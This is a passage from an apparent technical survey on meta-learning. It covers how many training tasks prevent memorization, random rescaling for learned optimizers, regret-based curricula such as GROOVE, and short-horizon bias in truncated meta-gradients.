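More tasks also make memorization harder, because a network of a given size can store only so many answers. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, measured how many tasks it takes to prevent memorization by making thousands of them from one dataset, MNIST. For each task, they multiplied every image by the same random matrix, which scrambled all the images in the same way, and shuffled the ten labels. A transformer, the architecture behind large language models, then read a sequence of scrambled images and predicted each one's label from the labelled images before it.

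Shuffling the labels doesn't rule out memorization here, because each shuffle is paired with one particular scrambling, so a network that recognizes the scrambling can predict the labels. To detect memorization, Kirsch and colleagues measured how much accuracy rose from the first prediction in a sequence to the last.

With few training tasks, accuracy didn't rise along the sequence, because the network had memorized the tasks and needed no examples. With more tasks, accuracy did rise, but only on tasks from meta-training, because the network was using the examples to identify which of those tasks it had been given. With at least $2^{13}$ (8,192) tasks, accuracy also rose on new scramblings, and even on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, after meta-training on digits alone.

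The resulting learning algorithm was general but fairly weak. After 99 examples, it correctly classified 73.7% of scrambled digits and 62.2% of scrambled clothing pictures, compared with 70.3% and 50.8% for a network trained on the same examples by gradient descent. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it reached 19.4% accuracy, about twice what guessing would achieve.

Model size also mattered, since only sufficiently large transformers generalized. But parameter count predicted success less well than the size of the network's state, the memory that holds what it has learned from the sequence so far. An LSTM's hidden state has a fixed size, while a transformer's state grows with the length of the sequence. Kirsch and colleagues found that different architectures with the same state size performed similarly, even with very different parameter counts. Their LSTM scored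 only 25.4% on the scrambled digits.

Adding tasks can also slow meta-training. When the network can't memorize, its loss may barely change for a long time (about 35,000 steps in one run) before it suddenly falls. More tasks lengthen this plateau, and some runs were still on it when meta-training stopped at 50,000 steps. Larger batches shorten the plateau, and using one fixed labelling in part of every batch removed it. The network then memorized that labelling first and learned the general method afterwards, so a little memorization early in meta-training can help.

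In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) chose a problem for which they could calculate the ideal behaviour. Each task is a vector $w$ of 8 numbers. A transformer reads up to 16 pairs of an input $x$ and a target $y = w^\top x + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, and predicts each target from its input and the earlier pairs. Meta-training uses a fixed collection of $M$ vectors drawn from a standard normal distribution, with fresh inputs and noise every time. The test uses new vectors from the same distribution.

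The best estimate for tasks from the training collection is a weighted average of the $M$ stored vectors:

$$\hat w = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}\, w^{(i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}$$

where $E_i$ is the total squared error of vector $w^{(i)}$ on the pairs seen so far. A network that uses this estimate has the lowest possible training loss but does badly on new vectors. For new vectors, the best estimate is ridge regression, which makes no reference to the collection:

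$$\hat w = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

The rows of $X$ are the inputs seen so far, and $y$ holds their targets. Both formulas are Bayesian solutions, but the first uses a prior that covers only the $M$ training vectors, while ridge regression uses the whole normal distribution as its prior.

With up to about 64 training vectors, the transformer behaved like the stored-vector formula. As the number of vectors grew, the transformer moved towards ridge regression and did much better on new vectors than the stored-vector formula. Raventós and colleagues then kept the number of training vectors, $M$, fixed and trained the transformer on more data for each vector. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 vectors, the extra data eventually made it behave more like the stored-vector formula and less like ridge regression. Above the threshold, extra data brought it closer to ridge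 regression, even on the training vectors.

The number of training vectors at the threshold is far too small to cover all possible tasks. A rough calculation shows that even with 32,768 stored vectors, the one nearest to a typical new vector is about a third of the new vector's length away. The threshold also rises slowly as tasks become more complex, from roughly $2^{14}$ for vectors of 8 numbers to $2^{15}$ for 16 and $2^{16}$ for 32, although the volume of possible tasks grows exponentially with dimension.

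Above the threshold, the transformer departs from the stored-vector formula predicted by the Bayesian theory of the previous section. It generalizes because it has not fully minimized its training loss. To test whether this was due to too little training, Raventós and colleagues trained a smaller model four times longer. The threshold did not move, and models above it kept getting closer to ridge regression. This makes undertraining a less likely explanation, though even longer runs could change the result. Models well below the threshold first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it, so stopping their meta-training early would have improved their performance on new tasks.

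The two studies seem to disagree about model size. Kirsch and colleagues found that a transformer had to be large enough to generalize. In the regression study, the smaller model needed fewer tasks than the larger one, with a threshold between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ rather than between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$. Both results make sense if a network needs a certain size to carry out a general learning method, and any capacity beyond that lets it memorize more tasks. The effect of size levelled off in the regression study, where widening the larger model did not move its threshold. Weight decay lowered the threshold, which also fits this explanation, but it made the model's predictions worse.

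Both thresholds come from transformers that learn in context on artificial tasks, so neither number should be assumed to hold for other systems. The 8,192 threshold is roughly where performance on new tasks appeared, while the regression threshold is where more data per task stopped making that performance worse. The regression study also suggests a check that doesn't require knowing the threshold. The rule can be meta-trained twice on the same tasks, with more data per task the second time, and the two results compared on new tasks. If the second result is worse, the rule needs more training tasks.

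### Sets of reinforcement-learning environments

Thousands of distinct tasks are hard to collect in reinforcement learning. Oh and colleagues trained Learned Policy Gradient, the learned objective from 2020, in only 15 kinds of environment, which they divided into three sets of five.

| Set | What the agent faces | Length of a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular grid worlds | Objects to collect or avoid, in positions that stay the same for a whole lifetime | 3 million steps |
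| Random grid worlds | The same kinds of object, in new positions every episode | 30 million steps |
| Delayed chains | A first action that determines a reward of 1 or −1 at the end of the episode | 1 to 2 million steps |

Each set requires something different from the learned rule. In the tabular worlds, an agent can store separate values for each state in a table. The random worlds have too many states for a table, so the rule has to train a neural network. The grid worlds also vary in size, in how often rewards appear, and in the maximum length of an episode, which ranges from 50 to 2,000 steps. The chains are up to 50 steps long, and the rule must credit an early action for a reward that comes much later. Some chains add random rewards along the way, and one adds 20 meaningless bits to the agent's observations.

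Besides varying the tasks, Oh and colleagues reset the rule's LSTM at the end of each episode so that it could not carry information into the next. This improved generalization in a preliminary experiment, and they attributed the improvement to the rule having less opportunity to exploit patterns specific to its training environments. They then used two Atari games, Breakout and Boxing, to choose among versions of the rule and its settings. Both are among the 57 games on which they reported results, so the Atari test was almost, but not quite, independent of the rule's development.

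*disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes Disco57, a rule meta-trained on the 57 Atari games. It works on the same principle as Learned Policy Gradient. The team tested Disco57 without further meta-training on ProcGen, a suite of randomly generated games, and DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds. They then added both suites to the training set and meta-trained a second rule, Disco103, on 103 environments. The final test used three domains new to both rules: the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

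Oh and colleagues report that the discovered rules performed well in environments not used in meta-training, even where the observations and actions were very different. They also trained agents with many more parameters, and on more data, than meta-training had used. The project page gives no scores for the held-out domains. The best-known figure comes from the training games, where Disco57 scored 13.86, according to davidlxu (2026), in *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*. This is the average of the middle half of the results, on a scale where 1 is human performance. Because it measures performance on the training games, the comparison with earlier, hand-designed algorithms on Atari does not test generalization.

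Performance rose as the team increased the number, diversity and complexity of the environments, and as agents gained more total experience. davidlxu likewise describes Disco103 as the stronger rule. But going from 57 to 103 environments increases both the number and variety of tasks, so comparing the two rules can't show which change helped. The regression study separated the number of tasks from the amount of data, and found that more data without more tasks can make a rule worse on new tasks.

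### Random rescaling for learned optimizers

A learned optimizer can also memorize, but it usually stores a step size. *Learning Gradient Descent* (Lv, Jiang and Li, 2017) illustrates this with the loss $f(\theta) = \lambda\|\theta\|^2$. The gradient is $2\lambda\theta$, so subtracting $1/(2\lambda)$ times the gradient reaches the minimum at zero in one step. An optimizer trained only on this loss should learn that multiplier. On a loss with a different constant $\lambda'$, each step then multiplies the parameters by $1 - \lambda'/\lambda$. If $\lambda'$ is three times $\lambda$, the parameters double in size and change sign at every step. If $\lambda'$ is a tenth of $\lambda$, they shrink by only 10% per step.

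Random rescaling makes a stored step size useless by changing the scale in every practice run. Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025), in *Celo*, used a simple version of it to meta-train the learned optimizer Celo:

1. Draw a task and the learner's random starting parameters $\theta_0$ as usual.
2. Draw a number $\tau$ between 0.001 and 1,000, uniformly on a logarithmic scale, and keep it for the whole run.
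3. Start the learner at $\theta_0/\tau$.
4. At each step, multiply the learner's parameters by $\tau$ before computing the loss, which becomes $L(\tau\theta)$.
5. Give the optimizer the gradient with respect to $\theta$, and let it update $\theta$.

At the start of the run, $\tau$ cancels out, so the learner computes the same function as it would without rescaling, but it then trains differently. Let $w = \tau\theta$ be the weights the learner uses. By the chain rule, the optimizer receives the gradient $\tau\nabla L(w)$, and an update of $\Delta\theta$ moves the weights by $\tau\Delta\theta$. At $\tau = 100$, the parameters start 100 times smaller, the gradients are 100 times larger, and the same update moves the weights 100 times as far.

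Gradient descent with a fixed learning rate $\eta$ changes $w$ by $-\eta\tau^2\nabla L(w)$, so its effective learning rate varies by a factor of $10^{12}$ over the range of $\tau$. Adam cancels the size of the gradient, but the effect of its steps still varies by a factor of $10^6$. No single step size works across such a range, so to do well on average, the learned optimizer has to infer a suitable step from what it observes during the run, such as the size of the parameters or the change in the loss.

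Lv and colleagues had introduced the method eight years earlier under the name Random Scaling. They drew a separate factor between about 0.05 and 20 for every parameter, so the optimizer could not rely on one scale even within a single network. They chose this version after comparing it with several alternatives, including scaling the whole loss.

The learned optimizer RNNprop was trained on the same small digit-classification network as Andrychowicz's optimizer, with runs of 100 steps. On the ReLU version of that network, where Andrychowicz's optimizer had already failed, the final loss was 1.05 for Andrychowicz's optimizer, 0.28 for Adam and 0.27 for RNNprop. With ELU, a smoother activation function related to ReLU, the losses were 13.51 for Andrychowicz's optimizer, 0.26 for Adam and 0.24 for RNNprop.

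RNNprop also worked better on long runs. On the original digit network, the older optimizer stopped making progress after about 400 steps, and its loss then rose sharply. RNNprop was still reducing the loss at 10,000 steps, 100 times its training length, although well-tuned conventional optimizers had overtaken it by then. The improvement is partly due to RNNprop's inputs, which are gradients divided by their recent typical size. To separate the effects of their changes, Lv and colleagues removed them one at a time and tested the results on the ReLU network for 1,000 steps. They concluded that Random Scaling contributed most.

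Moudgil and colleagues ran a broader test with their learned optimizer, Celo. They meta-trained it on only four tasks, all with the same small network and with images reduced to 8 by 8 pixels. The 17 test tasks included convolutional networks, transformers, language models and the training of another learned optimizer. They also meta-trained four earlier designs on the same four tasks, with and without rescaling. For each test run, they divided the final loss of the best tuned Adam run by the learned optimizer's final loss, so a score above 1 means the learned optimizer beat Adam. The table gives the average of the middle half of the scores.

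| Learned optimizer | Without rescaling | With rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| NNAdam, which adjusts Adam's settings | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| RNN-MLP | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Adafac-MLP | 0.89 | 1.05 |
| A smaller version of VeLO | 0.90 | 1.01 |
| Celo | 1.07 | 1.20 |

All five designs improved with rescaling, though NNAdam barely did. The optimizer's design also mattered, since Celo without rescaling still beat the other four with rescaling. Celo already removes some dependence on scale by multiplying each update by the size of the weights in that layer, so smaller parameters receive smaller updates.

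Training Celo in two stages made an even larger difference than rescaling. Celo has a network that computes an update for each parameter and a scheduler that sets the overall step size. Moudgil and colleagues meta-trained the update network first, froze it, and then trained the scheduler. When they trained both at once, the score fell from 1.20 to 0.89, and they report that the optimizer quickly overfitted to its four tasks. Most of the benefit of rescaling came from using it while training the update network. Rescaling raised the score from 1.07 to 1.16 when they used it only for the update network, and to 1.10 when they used it only for the scheduler.

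Rescaling a small set of tasks trains the optimizer on many scales of parameters and gradients, but does not add new data, new network architectures or longer runs. The 17 test tasks ran for 2,000 steps, the same length as the longest runs in meta-training, so Celo's scores do not show how it behaves on longer runs.

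## Choosing tasks with a curriculum

Researchers must decide how often to train the rule on each task. Uniform sampling, the simplest choice, always draws every task with equal probability. A curriculum changes these probabilities during meta-training, usually based on how well the rule performs.

Uniform sampling wastes computation because many randomly generated tasks yield little or no meta-gradient but take as much computation as useful ones. In reinforcement learning, researchers often call a generated task a level, as in a video game. If walls cut the agent off from every reward in a level, its return is zero under any learned rule, so a small change to the meta-parameters $\phi$ has no effect and the meta-gradient is zero. If a reward lies right beside the starting position, the agent will collect it under almost any rule, and the meta-gradient is close to zero.

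Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*, studied this problem with a generator of grid worlds. The generator chooses the size of the grid, the walls, the starting position, the maximum length of an episode and the number of objects. Each object has a position, a reward, a chance of ending the episode and a chance of reappearing after the agent collects it. Random placement of the walls rarely produces a maze in which the agent has to explore for a long time before it finds anything.

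### Regret and algorithmic regret

Practising most on the levels where the agent's return is lowest would fill the curriculum with unsolvable levels, because their returns are very low and practice never raises them. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* notes that training an adversary to generate levels on which the agent does badly also tends to produce unsolvable levels.

Regret avoids this by measuring how much better the agent could have done. Let $V_\tau(\phi)$ be the expected return, at the end of its lifetime, of an agent trained on level $\tau$ by the rule with meta-parameters $\phi$. The regret of the rule on that level is

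$$\text{Regret}(\phi, \tau) = \max_{\phi'} V_\tau(\phi') - V_\tau(\phi)$$

An unsolvable level has zero regret because no rule does any better on it. The difficulty is the first term, since finding the best rule for a level would take a separate meta-training for every level. Jackson and colleagues replace it with the return of an agent trained by a hand-designed algorithm $A$, and call the result algorithmic regret:

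$$\text{Regret}^A(\phi, \tau) = V_\tau(A) - V_\tau(\phi)$$

They usually use A2C as $A$, the standard algorithm that had outperformed Learned Policy Gradient on Atari. The table gives invented returns for three levels.

| Level | Learned rule | A2C | Best possible policy | Regret against best policy | Algorithmic regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward beside the start | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
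| No path to any reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maze with a distant reward | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

A curriculum based on algorithmic regret would choose the maze, where A2C's result shows that an agent can learn far more in one lifetime than it does with the learned rule. If the curriculum were based on the lowest return, it would choose the level with no path to a reward.

If one random level in 100 is a maze like this, uniform sampling uses mazes for 1% of practice runs. A curriculum that draws half its levels from a store of mazes and the other half at random uses mazes for 50.5%.

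### How GROOVE chooses levels

Jackson and colleagues built such a curriculum and named it GROOVE (General RL Optimizers Obtained Via Environment Design). It meta-trains the same kind of rule as Learned Policy Gradient, with meta-gradients, and differs only in how it picks levels:

1. Each practice run starts with a new agent. Half the time GROOVE generates a random level for it, and half the time it takes one from a buffer of up to 4,000 stored levels.
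2. The learned rule trains the agent. After every five updates to the agent, the outer loop computes a meta-gradient, so the truncation window $K$ is 5. It combines the meta-gradients from 512 runs in parallel to update $\phi$.
3. A2C trains a second agent on the same level.
4. When the lifetime ends, GROOVE measures both agents' final returns and calculates the algorithmic regret.
5. It records the level and its score in the buffer, which favours levels with high regret for replay.

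A replayed level gets a new score at the end of each run. As the learned rule catches up with A2C on a maze, the maze's regret falls and other levels take its place.

Scoring a level takes a lot of compute. For an ordinary agent, playing the level once is enough to estimate regret, but a learned rule has to train an agent for a whole lifetime for each score. Partly for this reason, the team selected from random levels instead of training a second network to design them. Their code still finished meta-training in three hours on one GPU, whereas the original implementation of Learned Policy Gradient needed 24 hours on a 16-core TPU.

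### Which levels help

Before testing the full curriculum, the team meta-trained Learned Policy Gradient on fixed sets of grid worlds and tested each resulting rule on four games from Min-Atar, a simplified version of Atari. Oh and colleagues had already found that the choice of training environments affects transfer to Atari, but their three sets differed in both the number and the kind of tasks, so the comparison couldn't separate their effects.

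Performance rose with the number of random levels, and the correlation was statistically significant overall and on three of the four games. But five grid worlds that Oh's team had designed by hand to emphasize chance events and delayed rewards produced a better rule than 64 random levels. On the game Asterix, those five beat even the largest random set, which had 1,024 levels.

Jackson and colleagues tested whether they could use algorithmic regret to pick good levels without a human designer. They meta-trained one rule until it stopped improving, ran it on 10,000 new levels and ranked the levels by regret. They then meta-trained a new rule on the highest-ranked levels. At every set size, training on high-regret levels gave a higher combined score for the four games than training on the same number of random levels. It also gave a higher combined score than training on the same number of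 handcrafted levels, although the game-by-game results were closer.

The advantage over random levels shrank as the sets grew. Beyond 64 levels, each kind of set did better on two of the four games. Jackson's team expected this, because a longer list includes levels with lower regret. The smaller advantage also means that when random levels are easy to produce, using more of them may bring much of the same benefit.

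The full curriculum keeps choosing new levels as the rule changes. On unseen grid worlds, Learned Policy Gradient without the curriculum earned less than 75% of A2C's return on nearly three times as many levels as GROOVE, which uses the curriculum. The two methods performed about equally well on the half of the levels where each did best, so the extra practice on hard levels had not made the rule worse on easy ones.

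The researchers then used both rules, which had been meta-trained only on grid worlds, to train agents on 57 Atari games. GROOVE had the higher average score on 39 games and Learned Policy Gradient on 17, with a tie on Montezuma's Revenge. Some of these differences are small and could be due to chance, but GROOVE was also significantly better on two measures that combine all the games. The team tuned the methods' shared settings using Learned Policy Gradient and reused them unchanged for GROOVE, which avoided a common source of unfairness in such comparisons.

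Results on ProcGen were weaker. GROOVE did better on two games, worse on one, and no differently on the fourth. The team had chosen these games because A2C, which fails on most of the suite, could learn them.

### Why a perfect policy is a worse comparison

The best policy in a grid world can be calculated exactly, so Jackson and colleagues could compare algorithmic regret with regret against a perfect policy. They also tried uniform sampling and two scores from earlier work on ordinary agents. Both scores use the errors in an agent's predictions of future reward, on the theory that large errors mean there is more to learn. One averages the size of all the errors, and the other includes only those where the outcome was better than the agent predicted.

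Algorithmic regret gave the best average return on all four Min-Atar games and significantly beat perfect-policy regret on each. The two scores based on prediction errors significantly beat uniform sampling on only one game. On the other three, the score that counts only better-than-predicted outcomes did worse than uniform sampling.

Prediction errors may be a poor guide for ordinary agents too. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) measures how much an agent can learn from a level as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its success rate. This is zero when the agent always fails or always succeeds, and highest when it succeeds half the time. The paper cites a 2024 finding that the score for pleasant surprises correlates poorly with this measure.

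It is more surprising that perfect-policy regret did worse than algorithmic regret, because it uses information that the other scores lack. The researchers attribute this to the perfect policy needing no time to learn. Suppose the invented example had a fourth level, a huge maze with a reward that no agent can learn to find within its lifetime. The learned rule and A2C both get 0 there, while the best possible policy, which goes straight to the reward, gets 0.80. Regret against the perfect policy is 0.80, more than for any other level, so the curriculum would keep choosing a maze that agents cannot solve in the time available. Algorithmic regret is 0, because A2C had the same lifetime and also failed.

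Tests with other comparison agents fit this explanation. An agent with an expert policy and one that acts at random both worked less well for choosing levels than A2C or PPO, another popular hand-designed algorithm. Using the random agent has the same fault as choosing by lowest return. In the example, the random agent might get 0 in the ordinary maze. That level would then score $0 - 0.20 = -0.20$, which is below the score of 0 for the level with no path to a reward.

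A2C also did better than PPO on all four games. This may be partly because PPO learned less well in the grid worlds, especially the hard ones, and so identified fewer levels worth practising. The team also points out that a rule of this form can represent A2C but not PPO, so some version of the learned rule can solve any level that A2C can, whereas PPO may succeed through techniques the rule cannot copy.

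The comparison agent therefore has to be competent, and the curriculum is limited by what that agent can solve. If A2C fails on a level that a better algorithm could solve, the level scores no higher than an unsolvable one. A level where the learned rule already beats A2C gets a negative score, even if the rule could still improve a lot there. Such levels come up mainly among the random draws that make up half of GROOVE's training. The outer loop still rewards every improvement in return, so the learned rule can outperform A2C.

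Training on the levels with the highest regret also gives only a limited guarantee about the other levels. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) analyses curricula for ordinary agents that always choose the levels with the greatest regret. Even at its ideal end point, this training guarantees only that regret on the remaining levels is no greater than on the chosen ones. If the worst level has an unavoidable regret of 0.5, the agent may have an avoidable regret of 0.5 on many others and get no practice on them. The paper proposes training in rounds, each covering levels that the earlier rounds left out. GROOVE's random draws partly protect against the same problem.

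Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions may not hold for more complex training worlds. They had only enough compute to meta-train on fast, simple grid worlds and test on a few benchmarks. On Atari, both learned rules also performed worse than the best hand-designed algorithms. The experiments show that choosing levels improves this kind of rule, but not that the rule is good enough to replace existing ones.

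### Two curricula for few-shot learning

GROOVE's agents train for thousands of updates, but in few-shot meta-reinforcement learning an agent adapts to a new task with very little experience. MAML, which learns the starting parameters for such an agent, is sensitive to the training tasks even in very simple problems. *Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Mehta, Deleu and colleagues, 2020) showed this with a point that starts at the centre of a square and must move to a goal. The agent adapts to each goal with one gradient step.

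The standard version draws each coordinate of the goal uniformly from −0.5 to 0.5, and all five training runs converged. Only three of five converged with a range of −0.3 to 0.3, two with −1 to 1, and one with −2 to 2. The researchers also used the −2 to 2 range for testing, so meta-training on the test distribution was not enough for MAML to do well on it.

Their curriculum, Meta-ADR, looks for tasks on which adaptation changes the agent's behaviour. A separate network, the discriminator, receives a record of the agent's actions and tries to tell whether they come from before or after the gradient step. A group of small policies proposes tasks, and each proposal earns

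$$r = \log f_\psi(y \mid D)$$

where $D$ is the record, $y$ is the correct answer (before or after), and $f_\psi$ is the probability that the discriminator assigns to it. Tasks on which the discriminator can easily tell the difference therefore earn more and come up more often. A further term pushes the proposing policies apart, so that they don't all suggest the same task. The method needs no extra experience, because MAML already collects data before and after each adaptation.

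In the navigation problem, Meta-ADR made training much more stable and improved results inside and outside the training range. The gains mostly disappeared on harder problems. Meta-ADR made no visible difference when a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", had to reach a goal, and the improvement was insignificant when the ant had to run at a given speed. It made results somewhat more consistent for a simulated humanoid running in a given direction.

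Meta-ADR also did not fix negative adaptation, in which the gradient step makes the agent perform worse. Mehta and colleagues had hoped to focus training on tasks where this happens. The score may be at fault, since the discriminator detects that behaviour has changed but not whether it has improved.

*Robust Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum-Based Task Sampling* (Matsumoto, Matsuba and Kujirai, 2022) uses the agent's scores directly to choose tasks. Its method, guided task sampling, combines two rules, one of which restricts the range of tasks. In the running problem, target speeds go from 0 to 3, and faster running is harder. The agent is first tested at evenly spaced speeds, and the speed with an average score becomes the border between easy and medium tasks. In the first half of meta-training, half the practice tasks are easy and half are medium, with none from the difficult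 region above them. In the second half, the borders move up in ten steps until the whole range is in use.

The other rule favours tasks with low scores. If $\bar f(\tau)$ is a running score for task $\tau$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and weighted towards recent results, the chance of choosing the task is

$$p(\tau) = \frac{1 - \bar f(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'} \big(1 - \bar f(\tau')\big)}$$

A tenth of the tasks drawn from the easy region are chosen without using the scores, so the agent still gets some practice on tasks it has already learned.

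On its own, the second rule sends the agent to tasks that it can't yet learn, which is a common problem with choosing tasks by low return. In the tests with the ant, it scored lower than the full method over most of the range. Restricting the range without using the scores gave much the same results as plain MAML. Only the combination did clearly better on fast running. The next table gives results for the ant and a two-legged robot called HalfCheetah after 1,000 rounds of meta-training.

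| Robot and measure | Guided task sampling | MAML with uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, average over speeds 0 to 3 | 44.08 | 44.51 |
| Ant, average over speeds 0 to 5 | −15.30 | −33.82 |
| Ant, best score at any speed | 71.71 | 87.41 |
| HalfCheetah, average over speeds 0 to 3 | 42.73 | 45.52 |
| HalfCheetah, average over speeds 0 to 5 | −6.12 | −27.46 |
| HalfCheetah, best score at any speed | 73.46 | 85.16 |

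Within the training range, the curriculum raised scores at high speeds and lowered them at low speeds, which made scores more even but did not raise the average. This trade-off is expected when a curriculum reweights the same tasks. The gain in the average up to a speed of 5 comes from speeds outside the training range, but that test adds only faster speeds, which the curriculum favours.

Matsumoto and colleagues also repeated the navigation problem on which Meta-ADR had done best. They used the same MAML code but did not find the strong bias towards particular goals that Mehta's team had reported. Their own curriculum improved average results on this problem by only 2 to 5%. Meta-ADR's clearest success may therefore have depended on an instability in MAML that does not always occur.

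### Curricula in 2025 and 2026

Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, tried a curriculum on an in-context learner, a language model with 8 billion parameters that learned to play guessing games and solve puzzles. Generating practice attempts is the main cost in this kind of training, and an attempt is wasted if the task is far too hard. To avoid testing every task, the researchers assumed that similar tasks are about equally useful. They had another language model sort the topics for the game Twenty Questions into easy, medium and hard. A bandit algorithm then chose among the three groups, with this quantity as its reward:

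$$\nu(\tau) = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the results on } \tau}{\text{average result on } \tau}$$

When every attempt at a task ends the same way, $\nu$ is zero. The bandit algorithm also adds a bonus for groups it has rarely sampled, so one unlucky sample doesn't rule out a group permanently.

After three rounds of training on 250 topics each, the curriculum improved the average success rate by 1.4% over uniform sampling, and the rate of succeeding at least once in four attempts by 3.3%. Those gains are small, and the test used new topics in the same game, so it doesn't show whether the curriculum helps with unfamiliar tasks. Tajwar and colleagues say that the method depends heavily on how well the groups are defined.

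A curriculum can also be a fixed order of tasks. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) trains an image classifier on one dataset after another, without returning to earlier ones, and reports that ordering the datasets by difficulty and similarity improves generalization. The paper treats training on all the datasets together as the upper limit for this approach, so a good order is mainly useful when the datasets can't all be available at once.

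Newer methods for ordinary agents edit levels as well as selecting them. *TRACED* (2025) describes ACCEL, which makes small edits to levels with high regret, and CENIE, which also favours levels that lead the agent into unfamiliar situations. Both could in principle be used to train a learned rule, but scoring each edited level would require a full lifetime of training.

*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) avoids the repeated computation by screening levels once, before meta-training. Each level is a small game whose rules and rewards come from random neural networks. Double DQN, a hand-designed algorithm, trains two agents on each game. A game passes if both agents beat the best single action and the best repeating sequence of actions, which removes games that are unsolvable or trivial. Gaspard then meta-trained a rule of the same type as Disco57 on 16 of the first 48 games to pass. Half of the 16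 were the games where the trained agents had the largest advantage over simple play, and the rest were chosen partly at random for variety.

The trained rule produced better agents than its untrained version on all 26 test games, including six designed by people, such as Breakout and a lunar-landing simulation. But its agents scored below DQN, an older relative of the screening algorithm, on all 16 training games and all six human-designed ones. The screen probably favours DQN, since it admits only games that a close relative of DQN can learn. Unlike GROOVE's scores, the screen also doesn't change as the rule improves, so training continues on games where the rule already works well.

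Gaspard's only meta-training run used screened games, so we can't tell how much the selection contributed. He proposes comparing training that repeats a fixed set of games with an equal amount of training on new games that pass the same screen. Tasks for such experiments could come from the generator in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which can produce billions of tasks at different levels of difficulty from a small number of settings.

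## Setting the length of the training runs

Before meta-training starts, researchers choose two lengths, the horizon $N$ of the practice runs and the truncation window $K$. Both are usually much shorter than the runs the rule is meant for. If $N$ is short, the practice runs never reach the later part of training. If $K$ is short, the outer loop can evaluate a rule incorrectly even within the horizon, because the window ends before the benefits of an update appear.

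### Why the windows are short

Memory is one reason to backpropagate through short windows of a training run. Backpropagation has to store the learner at every step, and a learner with a million parameters takes up about 4 megabytes. Storing the parameters alone therefore takes about 8 gigabytes for 2,000 steps, compared with 0.2 gigabytes for a window of 50. Recomputing some of the steps saves memory but takes more time. Long windows also slow down the outer loop, because it can update the rule only at the end of each window.

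Unstable derivatives are harder to get around. In gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, each step multiplies the derivative by $1 - \eta h$ in a direction where the loss has curvature $h$ (how fast the gradient changes). If the steps are slightly too large, so that $\eta h$ is 2.1, this factor is $-1.1$. The derivative then grows in size by a factor of about 7 over 20 steps and almost 14,000 over 100 steps. A network can pass through such a region and recover as the curvature changes, but the outer loop still receives a huge and nearly random gradient.

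Even an exact gradient may be of little use. In *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021) tuned a learning-rate schedule for a small regression problem with two parameters. The final result had many small dips as the schedule varied, and methods that followed the gradient got stuck in them, including one that computed the gradient exactly. Evolution strategies got further because their random perturbations smooth out the dips.

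*Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs, 2026) describes a related problem in algorithms that converge to a solution. The computed derivative of the solution eventually approaches the true value, but it can move away from it at first. Leaving the early steps out of the derivative reduces the error and saves memory. This works because the target is the solution itself. But a learned rule is judged on how fast and how far it gets in a limited time, so the outer loop can't simply leave out its early steps.

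### Short-horizon bias

Wu and colleagues traced the bias towards small steps to a conflict between steep and shallow directions of the loss. Their model is a quadratic loss whose minimum moves at random from one step to the next, much as a network's loss changes with each new batch of images:

$$\hat L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i h_i(\theta_i - c_i)^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the curvature in direction $i$, and $c_i$ is the momentary position of the minimum, which in this example has mean 0 and variance 1. Let $A_i$ be the expected squared distance of $\theta_i$ from 0. One step of gradient descent changes it to

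$$A_i \leftarrow (1-\eta h_i)^2 A_i + \eta^2 h_i^2$$

The factor $(1-\eta h_i)^2$ is the progress towards the minimum, and $\eta^2 h_i^2$ is the noise that the step adds. A large learning rate gives faster progress in shallow directions but more noise in steep ones.

Suppose there are two directions. The steep one has curvature 1 and starts at its minimum, so $A = 0$. The shallow one has curvature 0.01 and starts with a squared error of 100. The expected loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i h_i A_i$ plus a constant 0.505, which comes from the moving minimum and can't be removed by any learning rate. The losses below exclude this constant, so the starting loss is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.01 \times 100 = 0.5$, all of it in the shallow direction.

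An outer loop that looks only one step ahead would choose, at every step, the rate

$$\eta^* = \frac{\sum_i h_i^2 A_i}{\sum_i h_i^3 (A_i + 1)}$$

This rate starts at 0.01 and stays below 0.02. The table compares it with a constant rate of 0.5. The numbers are a worked example of the model, not results from the paper.

| Step | Best rate for each next step | Constant rate of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
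| 3 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| 300 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.36 | 0.17 |

The constant rate immediately moves the learner away from the steep minimum, and the loss rises by 30% in three steps. The steep error then stops growing, while the shallow error shrinks by 1% per step. From step 42, the constant rate has a lower loss than the cautious rate. An outer loop that scores the final loss of a 40-step run will therefore select the cautious rate, and one that scores the average loss will do so for runs of up to nearly 90 steps. The cautious rate would need about 5,000 steps to reach a loss of 0.17.

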